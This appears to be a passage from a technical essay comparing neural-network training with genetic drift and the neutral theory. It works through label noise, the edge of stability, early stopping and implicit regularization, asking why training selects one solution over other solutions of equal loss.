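According to Kimura (1987), in *Molecular Evolutionary Clock and the Neutral Theory*, the substitution rate of beneficial mutations, by contrast, depends on population size, how large the benefits are and how often such mutations arise. All of these vary between species, yet proteins change at roughly similar rates in very different lineages. Kimura had predicted that the genes of "living fossils", species whose bodies have hardly changed, would have changed as much as those of other species.

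The neutral theory explains how often one variant replaces another, but not why a particular variant succeeded. Two neutral mutations that each begin as a single copy have the same chance of spreading, so under Sober's condition drift can't explain why one spread rather than the other.

### Small differences and the null hypothesis

Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to mutations that slightly affect fitness. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* explains that selection's effect on such mutations depends on their advantage s relative to the strength of drift. Drift is weaker when the effective population size Nₑ, roughly the number of breeding individuals, is larger. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, gives the standard formula, in which an advantage of s multiplies the odds in favor of the better variant by e^(2Nₑs). If s is 0.00001, this factor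 is almost 500 million when Nₑ is a million, so selection decides the outcome, but only 1.2 when Nₑ is 10,000, so the outcome is largely left to drift.

Biologists also use neutrality as a null hypothesis, a prediction of what would happen without selection. Kimura tested whether proteins had changed at the same rate in different mammals. For one part of hemoglobin, the rates in six species differed no more than chance would predict. For insulin, the guinea pig's lineage had accumulated about 20 substitutions since the common ancestor, while five other lineages had accumulated between one and two each. Kimura suggested that the guinea pig's insulin had lost some of its constraints, so that more mutations had become neutral. He did not attribute the difference to beneficial mutations. Rejecting the null hypothesis showed that something differed between the lineages, but not that selection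 favored the changes.

Runs that differ only in their seed can serve as a similar baseline for neural networks. If two training methods produce different solutions, the difference is weak evidence that the method matters unless it exceeds the variation between seeds. In the parentheses task, changing only the starting weights or the data order sometimes changed the rule the network learned almost completely.

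### Noisy labels on a curve of solutions

The network with weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)² has a curve of solutions, ab = 1. Suppose that at every step the program adds random noise to the target, making it 2 or 0 with equal probability instead of 1. The target is still 1 on average. Let r be the network's output minus the noisy target. One step of gradient descent is then

a → a − ηrb, b → b − ηra

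and the new value of a² − b² is

(a² − 2ηrab + η²r²b²) − (b² − 2ηrab + η²r²a²) = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

The terms containing r, whose sign depends on chance, cancel out, leaving only r², which is the same whether the target was too high or too low. Every noisy step therefore reduces the imbalance between the weights, as long as η²r² is below 1.

On the curve, r is either 1 or −1. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance by 0.99, which halves it in about 69 steps. By then, a run that starts at (2, 0.5) has moved to about (1.52, 0.66), and after several hundred steps it is close to (1, 1). In a real run the weights also jitter around the curve, which makes r² slightly larger on average and the movement slightly faster. The average loss on the noisy targets is ½ everywhere on the curve, so all points on it fit equally well. Without the noise, r would be zero on the curve and the weights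 would stay at (2, 0.5).

The points differ in sharpness, which on this curve is a² + b². It falls from 4.25 at (2, 0.5) to 2 at (1, 1), the flattest solution. The movement is slower than ordinary learning because its speed depends on the square of the learning rate. At η = 0.01, halving the imbalance takes about 6,900 steps.

### Label noise in larger networks

In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved that label noise has a similar effect in any network with smooth activation functions and squared error. They squared the sensitivity of the network's output to small changes in the weights and averaged it over the training examples. For the product ab, this average is again a² + b². If the average can decrease along the zero-error set, label noise pushes the weights in that direction.

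Drift can change a network's outputs between its training examples. Blanc and colleagues fitted small ReLU networks to 12 points on a graph. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover ReLUs, because they have a kink.) Without label noise, runs from different starting weights produced noticeably different curves through the points. When label noise was added, training first fitted the points and then, much more slowly, simplified the curve between them.

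The proof covers only a short distance of the weights' movement. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended it to longer runs and showed that label noise brings the weights close to a point where the gradient of L + λR is zero. R measures curvature, and for small learning rates it is a quarter of the total curvature. The factor λ is ησ²/B, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size.

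Damian and colleagues also started a standard image network from two sets of weights that classified all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 76 and 48 percent of the test images, respectively. They continued training while randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2. The network that started at 76 percent matched the test accuracy of one trained by ordinary SGD from random weights, and the one that started at 48 percent came within about 1 percent of it. Total curvature fell as test accuracy rose. However, flipping labels also raises the loss on very confident outputs, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary descent on a changed loss.

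Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyzed how noise moves the weights along the zero-loss set when the steps are very small. Under label noise, the random part of the movement disappears in this limit, and the weights follow a predictable path along the set. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights move randomly along the set while also drifting toward flatter regions.

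In their main example, each weight is a difference of two squares. Label noise then favors solutions with a small weighted sum of absolute weights, where each weight counts in proportion to the average square of its input. In the two-weight model, with input (2, 1), this sum is 4|w1| + |w2|, which equals 9 at A, 10 at B and 5 at C. With small steps, label noise therefore leads to C, whereas training without noise from small initial weights ended almost at B. In the model's original coordinates, label noise would favor none of the three, because every step follows the direction (2, 1) and the weights can only move back and forth across the line of solutions, not along it.

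Label noise can also lead training to complete a matrix with the smallest possible nuclear norm, which gradient flow from small initial weights doesn't always do. In the experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), SGD with label noise found that solution, while SGD without the noise ended at solutions that did much worse on test data.

Most training doesn't add noise to the labels. The noise in ordinary SGD comes from the random choice of batches, and it vanishes if a network fits every example perfectly, because the gradient is then zero on every batch. Blanc and colleagues suggest that data might have the same effect as label noise if no network can fit it perfectly. Adding noise of ±1 to a label is equivalent to including the example twice with contradictory labels.

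### Is this drift?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, philosophers and biologists disagree about what drift is but agree that it involves chance. In the neutral theory, chance doesn't change a variant's expected share. If 30 percent of the gene copies in a population carry a neutral variant, its expected share in the next generation is 30 percent. By contrast, the imbalance a² − b² shrinks whether the noise is positive or negative, so we can predict that the run will approach (1, 1) without knowing any of the random labels.

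Label noise is therefore more useful than drift for explaining which solution training selects. An explanation based on label noise gives (1, 1) a higher probability than (2, 0.5) and describes the process that moved the weights to (1, 1), so it meets Sober's condition.

The strength of the noise also depends on where the weights are. Genetic drift is equally strong for all neutral variants in a population, but label noise moves the weights most where the loss is sharpest. The weights also don't always settle. Damian and colleagues give an example in which SGD with ordinary batch noise cycles forever.

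A single training run has no population either, so nothing corresponds to the 2N copies that cancel out in the neutral theory. The ratio of batch size to learning rate acts partly like Nₑ, since a larger ratio means less noise. Suppose an extra term made the loss 0.02 lower at (2, 0.5) than at (1, 1). With η = 0.1, noise of ±1 and one example per batch, λR is about 0.056 lower at (1, 1), which outweighs the difference in loss. With η = 0.01, it is only about 0.006 lower, which does not. As in Ohta's theory, whether a small advantage matters depends on the amount of noise. But when selection is weak, the outcome of evolution depends largely on chance, whereas label noise can predictably favor a solution with higher loss.

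With label noise, weights that keep jittering around (1, 1) have a lower average loss than weights jittering elsewhere on the curve, so an adaptationist could argue that (1, 1) has an advantage. At η = 0.1, the jitter adds about 0.05 to the average loss at (1, 1) and more than twice as much at (2, 0.5). This advantage disappears if the noise is equally strong in all directions. The weights then stray less far from the curve where the loss rises more steeply, and for small steps these two effects cancel. The average loss is therefore the same all along the curve, even with the jitter included, but the noise still pushes the weights toward the flatter part.

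### Neutral evolution of robustness

Evolution among equally fit genotypes can have a direction too. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* points out that proteins with the same structure differ in how many single mutations they can tolerate. Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Martijn Huynen showed in 1999 that large populations tend to evolve toward genotypes that tolerate more mutations, even when all the viable genotypes are equally fit.

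A chain of three equally fit genotypes, X, Y and Z, illustrates this. Each can mutate in two ways. Y can mutate to X or Z, while X and Z can each mutate to Y or to a lethal genotype. In a large population with frequent mutations, about 41 percent of individuals have genotype Y, because X and Z lose half of their mutant offspring and Y loses none. If mutations are so rare that the whole population nearly always shares one genotype, it spends a third of the time at each.

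This preference for robustness needs a varied population, which a training run doesn't have. Noisy training reaches robust solutions in another way. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024) illustrates it with the loss (xy)², which is zero along both axes and flatter around the x-axis closer to the origin. Suppose noise moves the weights from (3, 0) to (3, 0.1). Gradient descent then pushes y back toward the axis with a strength of 1.8 and pushes x toward the origin with a strength of 0.06. If the noise had moved the weights to (3, −0.1), the push on y would be reversed, but x would still be pushed toward the origin. Over many steps, the small pushes on x add up and move the weights to flatter parts of the axis.

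Ratzon and colleagues compare the result with "survival of the flattest", the idea that at high mutation rates, organisms that tolerate mutations well can outcompete fitter ones. The comparison is right about the outcome but misleading about the cause, because flatter and sharper solutions did not compete during the run.

### Representational drift in the brain

Ratzon and colleagues used this mechanism to explain representational drift, a puzzle in neuroscience. Some neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular place. Over days, many of these neurons change which place they respond to, even though the animal's surroundings and behavior stay the same.

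The researchers trained a small network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next, and added random noise to every weight update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. Over a much longer period, fewer and fewer neurons remained active, while those that did became more informative about the agent's position. From this and other simulations, Ratzon and colleagues distinguish three overlapping phases:

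| Phase | Loss | Number of active neurons | What each neuron responds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Falls | Changes | Changes |
| Directed drift | Steady | Falls | Changes |
| Undirected drift | Steady | Steady | Changes |

Only the last phase resembles drift in the neutral theory.

Nearly all of 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise showed fast learning followed by slow, directed movement. Gradient descent without noise produced no change once the loss had settled, which is good evidence that noise caused the movement. The direction depended on the kind of noise, and fewer neurons fell silent with label noise.

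Recordings of CA1 in mice and rats from four laboratories also showed fewer active cells over time and more information per cell. In a fifth set, where the mice already had six to nine days of experience, both measures were steady. The model predicts this pattern. However, Ratzon and colleagues chose the four sets because they thought the animals were still fairly new to their surroundings, and other processes could also make activity sparser. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* found that drift in mouse visual cortex most resembled the effect of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons. *Stability through plasticity* instead models drift as purely random movement that never affects the output.

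After the loss stops falling, it still limits where the weights can go. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports simulations in which the hidden weights drifted while the output weights kept adjusting to them, and performance stayed good. When the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden weights drift without a learning signal, performance got much worse. Selection plays a similar part in the neutral theory, where it removes harmful mutations and so keeps a population among the viable variants without favoring any of them.

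### Explaining neural codes without selection

Kim argues more generally that neuroscientists rely too heavily on selection to explain neural codes, the ways neurons represent information. Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons encode an animal's natural surroundings efficiently, for example by using few impulses. He later decided that redundancy also mattered, but still appealed to natural selection. Kim objects that researchers can always find some goal for which an observed code is optimal, so no observation could refute the claim that the code is optimal. Kim admits that historical explanations have the same weakness, since any feature has some history.

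Kim therefore asks when each kind of explanation is more useful. Vertebrates have small effective populations, typically between 10,000 and 100,000, so drift should affect them more. Yet many of their neural codes look efficient, especially those close to the senses. Kim argues that selection acts on the whole animal's behavior, so the levels underneath can vary as long as the behavior doesn't suffer. Kimura, too, doubted that the neutral theory mattered much for visible traits. One of Kim's examples of variation beneath stable behavior is a small group of neurons that drives a digestive rhythm in lobsters. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of it, and about a fifth produced the right kind of rhythm, using very different settings. This shows that many solutions exist, but not that drift determined which one a lobster has.

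The idea of levels partly carries over to neural networks. The training loss depends directly on a network's outputs for the training examples and only indirectly on the mechanism that produces them, so the mechanism is freer to vary. But selection can act on an animal's behavior in new situations, because that behavior affects its survival, whereas a network's outputs on new inputs don't enter the training loss. Its outputs on new inputs can therefore drift too. When label noise moves the two-weight model from B to C, its output on the training example stays at 5, while its output on the new input (0, 1) changes from 0 to 5.

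## Training that never reaches a minimum

Training often doesn't reach a minimum of the loss, and in those cases we can't explain a network's weights by saying that they minimize it. Large steps can prevent the weights from settling, and the weights can keep moving long after the loss has leveled off. Developers also stop most large training runs while the loss is still falling.

### Minima where gradient descent can't settle

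For the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, one step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηS)x

If S is less than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so x shrinks toward the minimum at zero. If S is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and every step lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than before. With many weights, the same rule applies separately to each principal direction of curvature. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima whose sharpness is at most 2/η.

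On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness is a² + b², and the stability limit for a learning rate of η = 0.5 is 4. At (2, 0.5) the sharpness is 4.25, so each step multiplies a small error by about −1.125. At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2, and a small error almost vanishes in one step. Both points have zero loss, but a run with this learning rate can settle at (1, 1) but not at (2, 0.5), unless it lands exactly there.

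With very small steps, a run from (2, 0.6) would end near (1.97, 0.51), where the sharpness is 4.15. At η = 0.5, the product ab instead jumps from 1.2 to 0.78, then to 1.23 and 0.75, and within five steps the loss rises from 0.020 to 0.031. But each jump reduces the imbalance a² − b², just as label noise does, which moves the weights to a flatter part of the curve. The jumps then shrink, and the run ends near (1.85, 0.54), where the sharpness is 3.70.

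The learning rate can thus determine which of several equal-loss solutions training selects. The two-weight model is an exception because the sharpness is 10 at every point on the zero-loss line, so A, B and C are all stable at learning rates below 0.2 and all unstable at higher ones.

### The edge of stability

The limit matters more in real networks than in this example, because training tends to move toward it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of many kinds of network during gradient descent on the full training data. The sharpness nearly always rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

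One of their networks was a VGG, a standard image classifier. Under gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, training would have needed a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, which puts the limit at 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness. Researchers still do not fully understand why sharpness rises. It rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize.

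Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the weights don't fly off once they pass the limit. Picture the weights in a valley, at a distance x from its floor in the sharpest direction. The loss there is about ½Sx² higher than on the floor, so a step that lowers the loss also tends to lower the sharpness S, and more strongly when x is large. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, one step gives approximately

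x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α is the rate at which ordinary descent sharpens the valley and β measures how strongly the oscillation flattens it. While x is small, y rises. Once y is positive, x grows and changes sign at every step. When x² passes 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and once it drops below 2/η the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

Damian, Nichani and Lee proved that, for a limited time, gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it were confined to weights with sharpness at most 2/η. The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable. In their experiments with two image classifiers and a small transformer, gradient descent stayed near the confined path throughout training, while gradient flow moved steadily away from it.

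### Following the average path

Usually several directions become unstable, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, therefore described only the average path. With one unstable direction, their "central flow" is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. Its value isn't a free choice, because only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. They compared the flow with actual gradient descent on six architectures, including transformers and convolutional networks. It generally stayed close to the real weights, and it predicted both the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve.

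The flow separates two effects of the learning rate. Doubling the rate makes training move twice as fast along the same path, but it also halves the permitted sharpness, which changes where the path leads. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had found that, for many networks, runs from the same starting weights follow the same path at different learning rates until each reaches its own sharpness limit. The runs had the same starting weights, data and loss function, so by Lipton's condition the learning rate explains why they ended in different places.

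The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the flow is less accurate at large learning rates, with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification), and in networks with ReLUs. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) gave the derivation a firmer basis by treating the loss as a steep valley with a slight tilt of size ε. If ε is 0.0001, the weights jump across the valley at every step, the cycles of sharpening and flattening take on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 10,000 steps. Berthier regards it as a well-supported conjecture that the path approaches the central flow as ε shrinks, but describes artificial cases where it does not.

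In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extended central flows to training with momentum and to Adam. The constraint on sharpness isn't exact, however. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η once several directions are unstable.

SGD with small batches settles below the limit. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this with the same two equations. Noise from the batches enlarges the oscillation, so x² reaches 2α/β at a lower sharpness. If σ² now stands for the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction, the sharpness settles below 2/η by about

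ηβσ²/(4α)

Smaller batches are noisier, so they lead to flatter solutions.

### Which examples the network learns

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested how much a limit on sharpness affects what a network learns. They trained small networks to tell cars from trucks. When a run reached the edge of stability, they continued it in two copies, one with the same learning rate and one with half of it. Halving the learning rate raised the limit, so the second copy could leave the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit.

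At equal training time (steps multiplied by learning rate), the copy at the edge had made more progress on images with wrong labels and on images that the researchers had altered to be far from typical. The other copy had made more progress on typical images and on images near the boundary between the classes. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers moved the altered images the same distance in random directions, which suggests that a group benefits only if its images pull the weights in a shared direction.

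Because both copies started from the same weights, this is strong evidence that the learning rate affects which examples a network learns. But Kwag and colleagues did not compare the copies at equal total loss, so the experiment doesn't show that the copies reached different solutions of equal quality. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew.

An adaptationist can accept all this and say that training finds the lowest loss available within the limit on sharpness, much as Maynard Smith treated constraints as part of an optimality model. The adaptationist can then still call the result an optimum, but this doesn't explain which solution training selects. When η = 0.5, every point on the curve ab = 1 with a between about 0.52 and 1.93 has zero loss and satisfies the constraint.

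### Weights that keep moving

With S = 4 and η = 0.5, training on the earlier loss ½Sx² is exactly at the limit. A run that starts at x = 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so the loss is 2 at every step. Someone who saw only the loss curve would think training had finished, although the weight never stops moving and the lowest possible loss is zero.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut note that the loss can converge without the weights converging. Jingzhao Zhang, Haochuan Li, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie found the same thing in large networks in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022). When they trained a standard image classifier and a language model, the loss leveled off but the gradient did not approach zero.

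Zhang, Li, Sra and Jadbabaie explained this with invariant measures, which are probability distributions over weight settings that a training step leaves unchanged. In the example, the invariant measure gives x = 1 and x = −1 a probability of one half each, because a step swaps the two. They proved that the distribution of the weights approaches one that is approximately invariant, so the average loss can be steady even while the weights keep changing.

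With noise, the distribution can forget where the run started. If each gradient contains independent noise of variance σ², and S is below 2/η, the variance of x settles at

ησ²/(S(2 − ηS))

For S = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 0.053, whatever the starting point. Without noise, the starting point can have a permanent effect. At S = 4 and η = 0.5, a run that begins at x = 2 alternates between 2 and −2 with a loss of 8, so its invariant measure differs from that of the run that begins at 1. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that training generally has infinitely many invariant measures. The fact that a run has reached one of them therefore doesn't explain why it reached that one, just as a low loss doesn't explain why training ended at A.

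The paper suggests looking at what the network computes instead of its weights, since statistics of the network's outputs can settle to the same values from different starting points. For example, two runs may stay near weight settings that differ only in the order of the neurons, so their weights never become similar even though their outputs vary in the same way.

### Cycles in SGD

Batch noise in SGD is much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, showed that with such noise the most likely paths resemble closed loops, and argued that SGD therefore does more than jitter around a minimum. They also showed that the weights SGD visits most often are generally not those with the lowest loss, because the noise helps determine how much time SGD spends at each setting of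 the weights.

Their analysis models the separate steps of SGD as a continuous random process. The central-flow paper argues that such models become gradient flow when the batch contains all the data, so they miss the oscillations at the edge of stability and can't be accurate at every setting. Even so, Damian, Ma and Lee's example confirms that uneven noise can produce cycles.

### What "the solution" means for a moving network

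When the weights don't settle, "the solution" could mean the weights at the last step, their average over the final part of training, or the whole distribution of weights. These can differ a great deal. In the run that alternates between 1 and −1, the last weight depends only on whether the number of steps was even or odd. The average is 0, which has zero loss, but the run never visits it. If the solution is the distribution, asking "Why A rather than B?" means asking why training spends more time near A than near B.

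People who use a network normally get its weights from one moment in training. If the final movement of the weights hardly changes the network's outputs, the choice of moment hardly affects what the network does, though it may affect the exact weights. Developers can reduce this movement by lowering the learning rate toward the end of training. This brings the weights closer to their average path, but it also raises the limit on sharpness, so it can start a further change in the solution.

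### Stopping early

Developers often stop training before the loss has converged. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½λ(w − w\*)², where λ is the curvature in that direction (not the learning coefficient) and w\* is the best value. Under gradient flow from w = 0, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate,

w(t) = (1 − e^(−λt)) w\*

Training therefore covers most of the distance in steep directions long before it has moved much in shallow ones. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss, has a similar effect. With a penalty of ½κw², the best weight is λ/(λ + κ) times w\*. If κ is 1/t, the fractions compare as follows:

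| λt | Fraction of w\* after early stopping | Fraction of w\* with ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The two agree closely in shallow directions, but ridge regression holds back the steep ones more. No single penalty gives an exact match, because κt would have to be 0.95 in the first row and 0.16 in the third. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimated the best-matching penalty from the slope that remains when training stops, and for early stopping in linear regression they recovered the expected penalty on squared weights. (Whether it makes sense to say that training has such a penalty is a separate question.)

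If training stops short of the minimum, the choice among solutions is harder to explain, even when there is only one minimum. After the training example (0.01, −0.02) is added to the two-weight model, only A has zero loss, but C = (4, −3) and the setting (2.04, 1.02) both have losses within 0.01 of zero. On the new input (0, 1), A gives 5, C gives −3 and (2.04, 1.02) gives 1.02. Cao and Yamins's argument that hard tasks leave few good solutions therefore helps explain the choice only if training gets close enough to the minimum to rule out the others.

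### Language models with the same loss

Developers usually plan the training of a large language model around a fixed amount of computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide that computation between model size and amount of text. They used the answer to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By their fitted formula, more text would have lowered the loss further, so training stops short of the minimum even when the computation is divided in the best way.

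Hong Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they do on later tasks. Using simplified datasets, they produced such models by training some for longer after convergence, making some larger and changing the training algorithm. Models with a flatter loss around their parameters tended to do better. All the models had reached the lowest achievable loss, so stopping early can't explain the differences.

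Later tests on ordinary language models found a closer connection between loss and task performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on a range of tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between pretraining loss and loss on other tasks depends mainly on the training data, and much less on model size, optimizer settings or architecture.

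These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for ways to separate loss from performance, while the later studies measured how the two are related under common training methods. Among ordinary models trained on the same text, loss predicts average scores well. It is less useful for predicting how a model solves its tasks, since networks with nearly equal scores can treat unusual sentences very differently, as McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT did.

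### When being close to the optimum is enough

An adaptationist can reply that organisms are never exactly optimal either, and biologists still explain wings by what makes flight efficient. By the same reasoning, a network near a minimum should have most of that minimum's features, and the remaining error needs no special attention.

This reply works for features shared by all equally good settings. In the two-weight model with the added example, every setting with a loss of at most 0.01 gives an output between 4.9 and 5.1 on the training input (2, 1), so being nearly optimal explains that output well. But it explains very little about the output on the new input (0, 1), where the same settings give anything from −3 to 5.

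The formula for early stopping shows which features have had time to approach their best values. In a direction with curvature λ, a fraction e^(−λt) of the initial distance from w\* remains. If λt is 10, this is less than a hundredth of a percent, and the optimum explains the weight almost completely. If λt is 0.1, about 90 percent of the distance remains, and the starting weight explains far more than the optimum does. Curvature changes during training in real networks, so they aren't this simple, but the same distinction probably applies. A language model that regularly got subject-verb agreement wrong would have a noticeably higher loss, so a low loss helps explain why a good model gets it right. How a model handles a kind of sentence that almost never occurs in its training text hardly affects the loss, so models with nearly optimal loss can handle such sentences in many different ways.

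## Whether implicit regularization is a hidden objective

An adaptationist can answer the argument about loss by proposing that gradient descent in effect minimizes L + R, where L is the loss and R is a penalty that nobody wrote into the program. Training could then select A over B because A has a lower R, and A would be the optimum of L + R.

Some earlier results have this form. R would be the norm of the weights for linear models trained from zero, and a measure of curvature for models trained with label noise.

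### The penalty in the step size

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived such a penalty by comparing gradient descent with gradient flow. Their derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. Following gradient flow for a time η takes the weights from w to about w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The last term arises because the slope changes along the way.
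2. Gradient descent uses the slope at w for the whole step, so it arrives at w − η∇L, without the last term.
3. A flow that passes through the points gradient descent visits therefore needs an extra term, −(η/2)H∇L, to cancel the difference.
4. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the extra term is minus the gradient of (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Gradient descent with fairly small steps therefore stays close to gradient flow on the modified loss

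L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

For example, with the loss ½x², a start at x = 1 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent leads to x = 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time leads to 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss leads to 0.9003.

This penalty is zero at every perfect fit, because the gradient is zero there, so it can't distinguish between them. Barrett and Dherin point out that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. The penalty can only change the path training takes. In the two-weight model it leaves even the path unchanged, because ‖∇L‖² is 20L and the penalty therefore only multiplies the loss by 1 + 5η.

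In the network with weights a and b, the penalty is (η/2)(a² + b²)L, which favors smaller weights as long as the loss is above zero. This explains why a² − b² shrinks slightly when training takes finite steps toward the curve ab = 1. Barrett and Dherin trained this network and found that larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller norms.

In one experiment, explicitly adding the penalty to the loss improved an image classifier's test accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation between learning rate and accuracy, because the learning rate η affects training in other ways. But the modified loss does not describe gradient descent accurately when steps are large. On the loss ½Sx², gradient descent jumps back and forth across zero when ηS is above 1, while gradient flow on the modified loss always moves smoothly toward zero.

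### What SGD adds

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to SGD that goes through all the batches once in random order. If there are m batches and Lₖ is the loss on batch k, then the weights after one pass, averaged over all possible orders, stay close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ‖²

The new penalty equals the old one plus a term that measures how much the batches' gradients differ from their average. If a network can fit every example, all these gradients are zero at a perfect fit, so the penalty is again the same for every perfect fit.

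When training examples contradict each other, the penalty can act as an R that favors one of several solutions with equal loss. Suppose the network with weights a and b has two training examples with input 1, one with target 2 and the other with target 0, each in its own batch. The loss is ½ everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but the penalty is (η/4)(a² + b²). At η = 0.1, this is 0.106 at (2, 0.5) and 0.05 at (1, 1), the same difference that label noise produced.

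Smith and colleagues describe the average over many batch orders, not the path of any single run. They also assume that the number of batches m times the learning rate η is small, which they call "an extreme approximation" because training usually involves many batches. For a single step, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a penalty that depends on the batch just drawn, so the objective changes from step to step.

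The penalty also depends on the optimizer. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding term for Adam involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the sum of their squares. This term typically works against reducing the sum, but it can penalize it, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training.

### Estimating the penalty from a trained network

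For most training methods, nobody has derived an R, so Rudoler and colleagues estimate it. They assume that the final weights minimize L + R, which means the slope of R must cancel the loss's remaining slope. They choose a family of penalties, such as κ times the sum of squared weights, and find the κ for which the penalty's slope comes closest to canceling the loss's.

For early stopping in linear regression, theory already gives the answer. In a direction with curvature λ, a run from zero that stops at time t ends where a penalty of ½κw² would put it, with

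κ = λ/(e^(λt) − 1)

The penalty thus depends on the data, through λ, and on the length of the run. Rudoler and colleagues tested their method on a regression with ten inputs, where the penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 free numbers. One run supplies only ten equations, so they combined runs on ten datasets and recovered the predicted matrix.

A simpler penalty, fitted to a single run with one number for each weight, differed from the theoretical one. Yet training with it and without early stopping gave exactly the same weights. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because ten adjustable numbers can cancel ten slopes however training produced them, as long as no weight is zero.

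They also recovered Barrett and Dherin's coefficient, η/4, by comparing single steps of gradient descent with a precise calculation of gradient flow. They present this as a check on their method and say it doesn't independently show that the penalty explains test accuracy.

Dropout was a harder case. Theory for linear models relates it to a penalty on squared weights, but in 480 networks trained on handwritten digits, the best such penalty canceled only a small part of the remaining slope. Rudoler and colleagues then retrained ten of the networks from the same starting weights, with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35 percent with dropout, 97.86 percent with neither dropout nor a penalty, and 97.85 percent with the fitted penalty. All the networks classified every training image correctly, so the loss does not explain dropout's higher test accuracy, and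 the fitted penalty does not explain it either.

Rudoler and colleagues caution that a close match doesn't show that training used a penalty. If training with the penalty gives the same weights, the two procedures are equivalent on that training set, but they may produce those weights for different reasons.

### A problem where every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a small matrix problem that rules out researchers' long-held hope that R would be some norm, as it is for linear models. The matrix has two rows, (x, 1) and (1, 0), and training must fill in the unknown entry x. The program writes the matrix as a product of two or more trained matrices. Any value of x fits the data. The most common matrix norms are smallest at x = 0, and every norm goes to infinity as x does.

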